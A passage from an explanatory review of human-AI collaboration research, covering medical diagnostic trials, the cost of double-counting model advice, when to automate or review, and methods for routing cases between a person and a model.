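*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an exception to the general pattern. Students with GPT-4o named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it, and they also beat the model alone. The trial had only 68 students and three vignettes, so it shows that people and a model together can outperform either alone, but it is weak evidence of how often they will.

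Reviews of the wider literature agree mainly that people perform better with AI assistance than without it. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a small average improvement over unassisted physicians (g = 0.20). Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 clinical studies in 2025, covering most of the range from older image models to language models. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports their finding that AI generally helped clinicians but that complementarity was less common than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the model's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other.

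Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies. Their review's best-known figure, an improvement of 4.88 percentage points in diagnostic and management scores, comes from only two studies. The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, runs from −32 to +41 points, so a hospital considering such a system can learn almost nothing from it about its own likely result.

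The same review found no overall time saving in the three studies that measured time. This matters because many organisations adopt models to relieve staff shortages. When a model only gives advice, a person still has to decide every case and also has to read the model's answer. Dividing cases between people and the model can reduce the work, as it did in the Spanish screening trial.

### Why double-counting favours automation

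*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how valuable independent advice can be, using the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Given only the doctor's flag, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the model also flags the patient, using different evidence, the chance rises to 83%.

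Now suppose the model examined the same X-ray as the doctor and flagged it because of the same shadow. The second flag adds no information, so the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the agreement as independent confirmation will estimate the chance at 83%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

The framework's main model applies the same idea to estimating a number, with squared error as the loss. The evidence consists of many equally informative cues. The person has seen some of them and the model has seen some, and λ is the share of the model's cues that the person has also seen. Precision measures how much a party's evidence narrows down the answer, and it rises with the number of cues. Write P for the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, H for the precision of the person's evidence and A for the model's. The losses are then:

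- Person alone: 1 / (P + H)
- Model alone: 1 / (P + A)
- Person who treats the model's evidence as entirely new: 1 / T + 2λA / T², where T = P + H + A

If the person and the model shared no cues, λ would be zero and the person's loss with advice would be 1 / T. The extra term is the loss added by the overlap, because some of the model's information is not new to the person and because the person counts it twice.

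An ideal user of advice, like the ideal decision-maker assumed in calculating information value, can allow for the shared part. They never do worse than the model, because they can always copy its answer, and they do better whenever they have a cue that the model lacks.

Here are the losses when P and H are both 1 and half of the model's evidence is already familiar to the person:

| | Model as precise as the person (A = 1) | Model 1.5 times as precise (A = 1.5) |
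|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model alone | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Person with advice, double-counting | 0.444 | 0.408 |
| Person with advice, ideal user | 0.429 | 0.385 |

The person who double-counts beats both baselines when using the weaker model. Their decisions improve further with the stronger model, but that model does better alone. The ideal user does better than the model alone in both columns, so the case for removing the person here depends entirely on how they use the advice.

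The automation threshold is the level of precision above which the model alone beats a person who double-counts:

A = [H − 2λP + √((H − 2λP)² + 8λH(P + H))] / 4λ

It falls as the overlap grows. With P and H still at 1, the thresholds are:

| Share of the model's evidence the person already has | Advice improves on the person alone when A exceeds | The model alone is best when A exceeds |
|---|---|---|
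| 20% | 0 (it always helps) | 3.11 |
| 50% | 0 (it always helps) | 1.41 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 85% | No attainable level | 1.00 |

When the overlap is 67%, advice from a weak model makes the person's decisions worse, so withholding it is better. Advice is the best arrangement only in the range between 0.68 and 1.10. Above 75% overlap, that range disappears, and the organisation should use either the person or the model, whichever is better.

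The paper concludes that improving models eventually overtake the team unless people get better at using them, but this also depends on which cues the model can access. In the paper's setup, those cues limit the model's precision. Where much of the evidence comes from examining a patient or talking to a family, that limit may be below the threshold for overtaking the team.

The nephrologists in the trials also seem to have made a different mistake, giving correct advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar finding by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The model outperformed 78% of the radiologists at ranking chest X-rays by risk, but its advice did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident, and did harm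 when the model was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore suggested letting the model read the cases it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure.

A strong enough model will outperform both people who double-count evidence it has already used and people who ignore its good advice, but the two mistakes need different remedies. People who double-count need to know which evidence the model has used. Telling this to people who ignore good advice could make them ignore even more of it, so they need a reason to accept the advice instead.

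### A team that beat the model

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which people did add something. The 69 participants played a game in which they chose how much of a product to order each period, while demand shifted and some orders never arrived. A standard formula recommended an order size, and a language model could use or override that recommendation. Each participant tried three arrangements, randomly paired with three sets of real sales data.

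| Arrangement | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person decides with the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model decides with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person decides with the language model's advice | **0.534** |
| Language model decides, with guidance from the person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the language model's advice beat the model by a statistically significant margin. They tended to step in when the model had reasoned badly, for instance when it failed to infer that an order had been lost. But when similar people gave occasional guidance to a similar model, the result was slightly worse than the model's score on its own. If Baek and colleagues had tested only that arrangement, they might have concluded that people had nothing to contribute.

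In the experiment, at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the set of sales data, did better with the model's advice than they or the model would have done alone. The average gain therefore can't be explained solely by strong players ignoring the model and weak players copying it. The researchers showed this without observing anyone both with and without the advice, using roughly the following reasoning. Suppose 60% of people with the advice score above some level, only 20% without it do, and the model alone doesn't reach that level. Then at least 40% of people must have beaten both the model's score and the score they would have got without the advice.

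The experiment had no group working entirely without help, so the human baseline is a person with the formula. That baseline was very close to the model's score, which favours a team. Ordering stock also gives quick feedback, which medicine often doesn't. The result shows that advice can work well when the person and the model are about equally good and the person can see something the model has missed. It gives less reason to expect the same when the model is much better than the person.

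Another way to benefit from people and models making different errors is to combine several people's answers with several models' answers, without asking anyone to weigh the advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that these mixed groups gave the most reliable diagnoses, because professionals could often compensate when the models failed, and vice versa. This study also used text vignettes, and gathering several opinions on every patient would be expensive.

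### Should a doctor check the model's work?

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that doctors may soon make a model's decisions worse. They claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI alone to be ready for some real clinical work by 2030.

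Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, whereas 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In another study, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also cites a randomised trial in which real patients reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with usual care.

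Most of these studies compare a model with unassisted doctors. The claim in the essay's title is about *assisted* doctors, and there is less evidence for it. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the review of 52 clinical studies and the earlier GPT-4 trial, in which the model scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%. In nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, the person made the decision with the model's advice. The essay's conclusion also covers doctors who review decisions that the model has already made, an arrangement those experiments hardly tested.

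A little arithmetic shows when the conclusion would hold for review. Suppose that the model is wrong in a share e of cases, and that a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overturns a share f of its right answers. Review reduces the number of errors when

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If the model is wrong in 15% of cases and the reviewer catches half of its errors, review helps as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than 8.8% of the model's right answers. If the model is wrong in only 1 case in 1,000, the limit drops to 1 right answer in 2,000. Emanuel also said in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that the better the model is, the more likely it is that a doctor's correction is wrong.

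This treats all errors as equally bad, though. If the errors a reviewer catches do 20 times as much harm as those the reviewer introduces, the limit in the second example rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100. Review could then be worthwhile even though it lowers accuracy.

Neal Khosla, one of the essay's co-authors, runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and another, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These financial interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at the essay's choice of evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies showing no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Several of the studies the essay cites in support also used models that have since been replaced. We can reasonably expect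 newer models to score better on their own, but that doesn't tell us how well a doctor would do working with one.

The paper acknowledges several of the problems. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. In some studies, doctors still matched or outperformed AI, including on cases with unusual features and on an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. Models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make them fail. The paper also makes an exception for radiology, where it argues that people and AI currently work best together. Nobody has settled who would be liable for an autonomous system's mistakes or how insurers would pay for its work.

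Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, replied that the claim remains unproven because the studies weren't of real-world medicine. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* gives an example of why this matters. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans, which is all a vignette study would have scored, but had no effect on how often treatment failed.

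The American College of Physicians says that AI should not replace physicians' decisions. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence". Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Emanuel and his co-authors mainly discuss who gets more decisions right. The associations are partly answering a different question, because they are also concerned with responsibility, judgement about a patient's goals and human contact. A model could diagnose more accurately than physicians without resolving those concerns. The associations also have an interest in the outcome because they represent doctors.

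For now, the evidence supports treating automation as a serious option for narrow tasks where the model clearly outperforms doctors on real cases. It doesn't justify assuming that either keeping or removing a doctor's check on the model is harmless.

### Matching the arrangement to the case

The two baselines narrow the choice considerably, but an organisation also needs to consider the joint error table, how serious each kind of error is and what the law requires. If the law requires a person to decide, measuring the model alone is still useful, because the difference between its loss and the team's shows how much accuracy is lost by keeping that rule. Better advice may reduce that difference.

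Many experiments support the use of advice, while fewer studies, mainly in screening, support dividing cases. The table's rows on automation and review are based more on reasoning than on trials with real patients. An organisation may also need to use different rows for different kinds of case.

| How the two baselines compare | Error costs and legal limits | Arrangement to try first |
|---|---|---|
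| The person is clearly better, and the model corrects some of the person's errors | Any | Advice, with the person deciding |
| They are about equally good and make different errors, but nobody can tell in advance who will be right | Each case justifies the person's time | Advice, with both parties answering independently first |
| Each is better on kinds of case that staff can recognise in advance | The law lets the model decide its share | Division of cases |
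| The model is clearly better on every kind of case | Errors are reversible or minor, and the law allows automation | Automation, with people auditing a sample |
| The model is clearly better overall, but a few of its errors are dangerous and a reviewer can spot them | Those errors cost far more than a wrongly overturned answer | Review, with the person intervening only for listed dangers |
| The model is clearly better | The law requires a person to decide | Advice, with the model-alone loss reported beside the team's |
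| The person is better, and the model corrects almost none of the person's errors | Any | The person alone |
| One or both baselines are unknown | Any | Current practice, while the model answers the same cases without anyone acting on its answers |

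## Setting the rule that sends each case to the person or the model

An organisation that divides cases between a person and a model needs a rule for assigning each case. The best rule is easy to state, but it depends on how well the person would do on a case they haven't seen yet.

### The best rule

Suppose a doctor and a model each classify 1,000 skin lesions as benign or malignant. In this invented example, the doctor's overall accuracy is 80% and the model's is 85%, the same as in the joint error table.

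| Kind of lesion | Cases | Model right | Doctor right | Change if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 500 | 480 (96%) | 415 (83%) | −65 |
| Atypical | 400 | 320 (80%) | 310 (77.5%) | −10 |
| Unpigmented | 100 | 50 (50%) | 75 (75%) | +25 |

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the team's loss as the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the person's loss on the rest:

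L(team) = average over all cases of [(1 − r) × model's loss + r × (person's loss + c)]

Here r is 1 for a deferred case and 0 for one the model keeps, and c is the cost of the person's time, in the same units as the loss. Each case contributes only one of the two terms, and the choice for one case doesn't affect any other. To minimise the total, we therefore pick the smaller term for each case, which means deferring whenever

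person's expected loss + c < model's expected loss

Both expectations depend on the case information the rule can use, which may be less than the person will learn by examining the patient.

If the doctor's time is free, the best rule defers only the unpigmented lesions. It gives 480 + 320 + 75 = 875 correct decisions, compared with 850 for the model alone. Deferring the atypical lesions as well lowers the total to 865. The whole improvement comes from the 100 deferred cases, where the doctor is 25 percentage points more accurate than the model (this difference is called the effect on deferred cases).

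Those 100 readings prevent 25 errors, or one error for every four readings. If an error counts as 1 point, deferral stops being worthwhile once c, the penalty for each reading, reaches 0.25. To set c, an organisation has to state openly how many readings it will accept to prevent one error, which is uncomfortable but better than leaving that decision to whoever picks a threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the doctor will be as accurate on deferred cases as in past records, but routing can change how people perform.

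### Using only the model's confidence

The oldest method, which Mozannar and Sontag trace to work by Chow in 1970, assigns a fixed penalty to each case the model defers to a person. If a deferral counts as 0.2 of an error, the model should decide only when it is at least 80% confident. A related approach, selective classification, fixes the share of cases to defer and defers those where the model is least confident.

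In the skin example, the best rule is a threshold of 60%, which defers only the unpigmented lesions. A threshold of 90% also defers the atypical ones. The method works here because the doctor happens to be good at the lesions that are hardest for the model.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that is unreliable on unpigmented melanoma and passes such cases to a doctor who is even worse at them. If the doctor in our example were right on only 40% of the unpigmented lesions, deferring them would result in 840 correct decisions, fewer than the model makes alone. The threshold would still defer them, because it doesn't depend on the doctor's accuracy.

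Madras and colleagues prove that deferral reduces to a confidence threshold when the person's loss is the same on every case. That condition may be roughly true of a panel that is nearly always right, but not of one busy doctor, whose loss varies from case to case.

The two-threshold rule for mammograms is a version of the same idea. A clinic can tune the two cut-offs on the team's results rather than the model's alone, which partly accounts for the radiologists' skill. But the rule treats two scans with the same score the same way, even if radiologists are excellent at reading one kind and poor at reading the other.

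A confidence threshold can also be unfair. If a model is less certain about patients from one group, the threshold sends more of them to the doctors, even if the doctors are biased against that group. Madras and colleagues suggest deferring such cases to the doctors less often, provided the model is less biased than they are.

### Predicting when the person will be right

The obvious improvement is to estimate the person's accuracy as well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a method from 2019 that does this with two separately trained models:

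1. Train a model to predict the correct answer, ignoring the person.
2. Train another to predict, from the same information about the case, whether the person will get it right.
3. Defer if the person's predicted accuracy, less the cost of their time, is higher than the model's confidence.

Peng and colleagues showed that following the more confident party can fail even when both are calibrated, so the rule needs an estimate of the person's accuracy on each kind of case. Suppose again that the doctor is right on only 40% of unpigmented lesions, which lowers their overall accuracy to 76.5%. A rule that used this average for every case would compare 76.5% with the model's 50% on unpigmented lesions and send them to the doctor, even though they are the cases the doctor handles worst.

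*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a calibrated routing rule minimises the team's loss only if its estimates are detailed enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the model is. The estimates needn't otherwise be exact. For example, putting the doctor at 60% on unpigmented lesions when the true figure is 75% leads to the same decision, since both are above 50%.

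They also recommend giving the rule both the model's prediction and the features of the case. Most systems estimate the person's accuracy from the features alone, so the rule has to learn where the model is strong without the model's prediction.

### Training the model and the rule together

A model that will decide only some cases doesn't need to be good at all of them. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with a majority and a minority group of cases. The person classifies the majority perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight line between the two possible answers. A line fitted to all the cases separates the answers poorly in both groups. If the developers train the model and the routing rule together, they can fit the line to the minority, where a straight line works, and have the rule send the majority to the person.

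Specialising the model in the cases it will decide should help most when data is scarce or the model is simple, because a powerful model with plenty of data doesn't have to lose accuracy on some cases to do well on others. Specialising also makes the model worse at the cases it never decides, so its accuracy over all cases is no longer a fair baseline for how well a model would do alone. An organisation that wanted to automate everything would train a different model.

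Training the model and the rule together is difficult because training algorithms usually make small adjustments that each lower the loss a little. A small adjustment normally changes none of the answers, so the number of errors stays the same until an answer flips. The model also only needs to learn the cases the rule sends it, while the best rule depends on which cases the model has learned.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that it is hard to learn a model together with the rule that decides when to defer to a person. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a linear model that makes no errors, if one exists. With deferral, even when some linear model and linear rule together make no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe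 is false.

Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smoother loss designed so that lowering it should also lower the real one. Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice to defer with a probability of deferring and trained on the expected loss. According to Mozannar and colleagues, this loss is hard to optimise in practice.

Mozannar and Sontag's solution was to treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model spreads its probability over the ordinary answers and "defer", and the loss on each training case is

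−log(probability of the correct answer) − h × log(probability of "defer")

where h is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The model is therefore always rewarded for putting probability on the correct answer, and on "defer" only when the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the probabilities settle in proportion to each option's chance of being right. If the model in our skin example is as accurate as its information allows, this gives:

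| Kind of lesion | Probability of the model's best answer | Probability of "defer" | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.96 / 1.83 = 0.52 | 0.83 / 1.83 = 0.45 | Model decides |
| Atypical | 0.80 / 1.775 = 0.45 | 0.775 / 1.775 = 0.44 | Model decides |
| Unpigmented | 0.50 / 1.75 = 0.29 | 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.43 | Defer |

Choosing the larger probability reproduces the best rule. Statisticians call a surrogate with this property consistent.

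Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and unrestricted models, so it may not help with the simple models that organisations use when they have little data. Mozannar and colleagues built a small artificial dataset on which a linear model and a linear rule for assigning cases could together make no errors, and none of the earlier methods found a good pair. They proposed an exact search, which works only on moderately sized problems, and a new surrogate loss, which recovers a perfect pair when one exists.

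*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several surrogates for teams with more than one expert inherited the older flaw because researchers had built them from the earlier losses. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds that losses which treat deferral as an extra answer can underfit, meaning the model fails to learn patterns in the data.

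The separately trained version looks like the better starting point for most organisations because it works with a purchased model they can't retrain, and staff can inspect its predictions of human accuracy. Joint training is worth testing against it when an organisation builds its own model and that model is too simple to handle every kind of case.

### Limited time and several experts

Nothing so far limits how many cases the rule defers. But a clinic may have one doctor and a fixed number of appointments, so Mozannar and colleagues let the designer cap the share of cases that the rule defers.

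When there is a cap on how many cases the doctor can read, the clinic should rank cases by how much the doctor is expected to improve on the model, rather than by the model's uncertainty, and send the doctor the highest-ranked cases up to the cap. If the doctor can read only 60 of the 1,000 lesions, all 60 should be unpigmented, which gives an expected 865 correct decisions. Each additional lesion the doctor could read would then prevent a quarter of an error on average, a figure the clinic can use when arguing for more staff.

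A cap sets the most cases the rule can defer, but the best rule may defer fewer. If the doctor has time for 500 lesions, the best rule still defers only 100, because using the other 400 places for atypical lesions would add errors. Managers may find it hard to accept an idle doctor, though the doctor could spend the spare time on the deferred cases.

The cap also applies to the average share of cases deferred to the doctor. On a day with unusually many unpigmented lesions, a fixed rule would defer more cases than the doctor could read, so the clinic needs to decide in advance whether the extra cases wait or go to the model.

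With several experts, the best rule sends each case to the one with the lowest expected loss plus fee. Suppose that a general practitioner is wrong on 25% of unpigmented lesions and charges a fee equivalent to 0.05 of an error per case, while a dermatologist is wrong on 10% and charges 0.15. Their totals are 0.30 and 0.25, so the dermatologist should get the case. If the dermatologist's fee rose to 0.25, their total would be 0.35, and the general practitioner should get it instead.

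Montreuil and colleagues extend this to deciding what additional information an expert should receive, such as the result of a further test. The rule must choose before anyone has seen the information, so it compares the expected reduction in errors with the cost of obtaining it. They warn that a reasonable-looking surrogate can pick the wrong expert. For example, if one expert has a total cost of 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way, the best choice is the first expert without the information. But a surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information rates the two experts at 0.60 and 0.40, and so picks the second. It counts the 0.90 against the first expert even though nobody would choose that option. It is worth trying a trained rule on a few cases like this, where the answer is obvious,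 before trusting it.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* that an expert's answer may also be worth paying for even if it is usually wrong. Their example is a weather forecaster who tracks daily changes well but always predicts temperatures that are too high. If the forecasts are 4 degrees too high on average and otherwise have a squared error of 1, their total squared error is 17. A model with a squared error of 9 would never consult this forecaster if it had to use the forecasts unchanged. But subtracting 4 degrees reduces the forecaster's error to 1, so a forecast is worth any fee below 8.

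One method learns both the routing rule and how to correct experts' answers while the system is running. An expert whose answers the system hasn't yet learned to correct looks worse than they are. If the rule stops consulting that expert, the system no longer collects the answers it needs to discover this. The method therefore favours experts whose corrected answers could still turn out to be good. A simpler safeguard, which helps with any routing rule, is to send the person a small random sample of the cases that the model would normally handle.

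### Who decides where a case goes

The routing decision can rest with the model, with a separate rule or with the person, and each needs something different to be accurate.

| Who routes the case | What they compare | What must be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its own confidence with a threshold | The model's confidence, and the assumption that the person does equally well on all deferred cases |
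| A separate rule | The model's confidence with the person's predicted accuracy | Both estimates, in enough detail to show where the person is better |
| The person | Their own expected performance with the model's | The person's judgement of who is better on each kind of case they can recognise |

A jointly trained model belongs in the middle row, because its "defer" output contains an estimate of the person's accuracy.

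Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the more specialised the person's expertise, the more detailed a separate rule's estimates have to be. A rule detailed enough to predict everything the person gets right would contain much of what the person knows, and the team might no longer need that person.

The opposite problem arises when the person relies on information that the rule can't use. Suppose that half of the 400 atypical lesions belong to patients who tell the doctor something revealing, such as how fast the lesion has grown. The doctor is right on 95% of those and 60% of the others, which averages 77.5%. The model is right on 80% of both. A rule based only on the image would compare the doctor's 77.5% with the model's 80% and leave all 400 to the model, which would get 320 right. Sending the doctor just the 200 cases with revealing answers would get 190 + 160 = 350 right. More training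 data wouldn't recover those 30 cases, because the image doesn't show which half a case belongs to. The clinic would have to record the patient's answer before routing the case, or let somebody who has spoken to the patient decide.

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, study a setting where the person decides which cases to give the model. The person identifies the kind of case, compares how well they and the model usually do on that kind, and either acts or hands the case over without reviewing the result. The designer must therefore choose a model knowing that people will use it only for some cases. For example, if customers of a flight-booking assistant always arrange business trips themselves, its designers should train it on personal travel, even if that makes it worse at booking business trips.

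They illustrate this with 16 equally likely situations in which the task is to choose a number, with squared error as the loss. The person can distinguish four kinds of situation and the model can distinguish four others. In one of the person's kinds, the right number is always 40, so the person makes no errors there. Those situations distort what the model learns about the rest. The losses in their example work out as follows:

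| | Model trained on every situation | Model trained only on what the person hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 204 | 204 |
| Model alone | 202 | 268 |
| Team | 54.5 | 5.3 |

The model that performs worse alone makes the team's loss about ten times smaller, so an organisation that compared the two models by their standalone results would buy the wrong one.

Finding the best model for such a team is computationally hard in general, but Greenwood and colleagues found efficient methods for several settings, including when the person or the model can observe only a few features. A practical alternative is to release a model, see which cases people hand over to it, retrain it on those cases, and repeat. In their simulations, this often performed well but didn't always find the best model.

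The analysis assumes that people know whether they or the model will do better on each kind of case, which is a strong assumption given how often the nephrologists and radiologists in earlier trials rejected good advice. An organisation that leaves routing to its staff should at least show them their own and the model's past results for each kind of case. It should also expect to save less time, because somebody has to look at every case long enough to decide where it goes.

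### Adding assisted reading as an option

In most of this theory, each case goes to either the person or the model. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option, a person who has seen the model's answer. This option needs its own estimate because seeing a prediction changes how people answer.

The researchers used existing records of 159 radiologists assessing 324 chest X-rays with and without a model's help. For two findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality, their system chose between the model alone, an unaided radiologist and an assisted radiologist for each X-ray. They scored each answer as 1 minus the distance between the reported probability and the truth, so reporting 80% when the finding was present scored 0.8. They then subtracted a penalty whenever a radiologist took part, and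 compared the system's score with that of the best single method applied to every X-ray.

| Cost of involving a radiologist | Average gain over the best single method | Share sent to a radiologist, airspace opacity | Share sent to a radiologist, cardiomediastinal abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 53.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 7.7% | 0% |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 0% | 0% |

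The same trained system produced every row with only the cost changed, so a hospital could adjust the rule without retraining the system as its radiologists became busier.

The gains are small, come from 65 test X-rays and depend partly on a weak comparison, because the best single method had to be the same for both findings. When radiologists' time was free, that method was assisted reading, although the model alone did better on cardiomediastinal abnormalities (0.768 against 0.743). A simple rule, with assisted radiologists checking for airspace opacity and the model checking for cardiomediastinal abnormality, would have achieved about half of the gain with radiologists' time free and about four-fifths at a cost of 0.02. Nobody could have been sure of choosing that rule before seeing the test results, but a routing system should have to beat simple rules like it, which are also much easier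 to explain to radiologists.

### Releasing answers without review

An organisation that lacks the records to estimate how accurate its staff are on each kind of case can still ask which of the model's answers are safe to release unchecked.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, provide a statistical guarantee for this. In their set-up, one language model writes an answer and another scores it and gives feedback, for up to ten rounds. A release rule consists of a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If no answer reaches the score in time, the task goes to a person. The method works as follows:

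1. The organisation sets a tolerance, such as a 5% error rate among released answers, and an acceptable risk of choosing a rule that exceeds it, such as 10%.
2. Experts grade a sample of the answers that each candidate rule would release.
3. For each rule, a test calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. If that is unlikely enough, the rule is a candidate for approval.
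4. The test applies a stricter standard when there are more candidate rules, because with many rules one could pass by luck.
5. The organisation uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If none passes, people do every task.

With only one candidate rule, 45 correct answers out of 45, or 76 out of 77, would be enough for approval. The guarantee doesn't require the second model's scores to be calibrated, or even good, because it is based on the experts' grades. Poor scores only reduce the number of answers the rule releases.

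Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a tolerance of 5%. The average share of tasks automated rose from 2.50% with 1,000 graded answers to 24.17% with 5,000, and about 1.20% of released answers were wrong.

These averages make the rise look more gradual than it was. The researchers repeated the procedure 30 times at each sample size. With 1,000 grades, they approved no rule in 27 repetitions. In the other three, they approved a rule that automates 25% of tasks. With 5,000 grades, they approved the same rule 29 times. The extra grades gave them the evidence they needed to use a rule that was already safe, without improving the models.

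Trusting the second model's scores was much riskier. Rules that released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 automated 77% to 87% of tasks, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong.

The closer a rule's true error rate is to the tolerance, the more grading it takes to show that the rule is safe. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of grades needed, and Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this. In their simulations, a gap of 5 percentage points required 600 grades and a gap of 1 point required 16,300. On a set of harder questions, the strictest rule had an error rate of only 1.48%, but 800 grades were never enough to approve it at a tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, they were enough in 22 of 30 repetitions.

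The upfront effort can be considerable. The rule saves one task in four, so if grading an answer takes as long as doing the task, the time spent on 5,000 grades is recovered only after 20,000 tasks. The grades in the study came from the benchmark's answers, which the researchers corrected where necessary, so the results don't show how much experts would disagree.

The guarantee covers the average error rate among released answers, on tasks like those in the sample and with the same models. The errors could still be concentrated in one kind of question. The guarantee also doesn't show whether a person would have done better. If staff make errors on only 0.5% of the easy questions that the rule releases, automating those questions with a 1.2% error rate adds errors, even though the rule is well within its tolerance. Whether that is acceptable depends on c, the cost of staff time, as it does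 in the best rule.

### The records a routing rule needs

Training a routing rule, like building the joint error table, requires both the person's answer and the correct answer for each case, so the data takes a lot of work to collect. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the correct answer for a chest X-ray could come from the consensus of three or more radiologists and the person's answer from another radiologist outside that panel, so one training case can require at least four radiologists.

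The person also has to answer cases of every kind, including those the model will eventually keep. Records from a clinic that already routes its cases show how well doctors do on deferred cases, but reveal very little about how they would do on the rest.

The closer the person and the model are in accuracy, the more cases it takes to tell which is better. For the unpigmented lesions, 100 cases are enough to place the doctor's accuracy between about 65% and 83%, well above the model's 50%. For the atypical lesions, the gap is only 2.5 points, so it would take around 2,000 cases to be reasonably sure which is better, assuming their errors are unrelated. The choices that need the most data also matter least. Wrongly deferring every atypical lesion loses 10 correct decisions in 1,000, while wrongly keeping the unpigmented ones loses 25.

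Pooling answers from many people makes the data easier to collect. Madras and colleagues argue that people tend to make similar errors, so a rule trained on some decision-makers could work for others. That seems reasonable for a large department where any of 20 radiologists might read the next scan. A pooled rule is riskier for a clinic with two doctors, because one of them may be much better than the pooled average at unpigmented lesions. Even an estimate made for one doctor goes out of date as their skills change.

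Because real records are so expensive, much of the research has used simulated people. Madras and colleagues added artificial decision-makers to real datasets, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for their chest X-ray tests. Such experiments can show that a method learns a pattern of human strengths and weaknesses if one exists, but not how strong or stable that pattern is among a particular hospital's doctors. A hospital should therefore collect a few hundred paired answers of its own before paying for a sophisticated routing system.

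## Designing the advice and allowing for how people respond

A person's accuracy changes with the mix of cases they receive, the message that accompanies the cases and the advice on the screen. Most routing rules take an estimate of accuracy from past records or a simulated expert and apply it unchanged to the cases they defer, which assumes that accuracy doesn't depend on how or why a case reached the person. Under this assumption, a doctor who is right on 75% of unpigmented lesions in an ordinary clinic would also be right on 75% of them when they arrive one after another, marked as too difficult for the model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) noted how common the assumption was and tested it in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. The evidence against it comes from their experiment and several later ones.

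### The mix of deferred cases

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first looked at which cases deferral rules send to people. They trained three rules on chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung, a task in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. One rule deferred the cases where the model was least confident, another also predicted the person's errors, and the third used the joint training method of Mozannar and colleagues. When the rules deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class.

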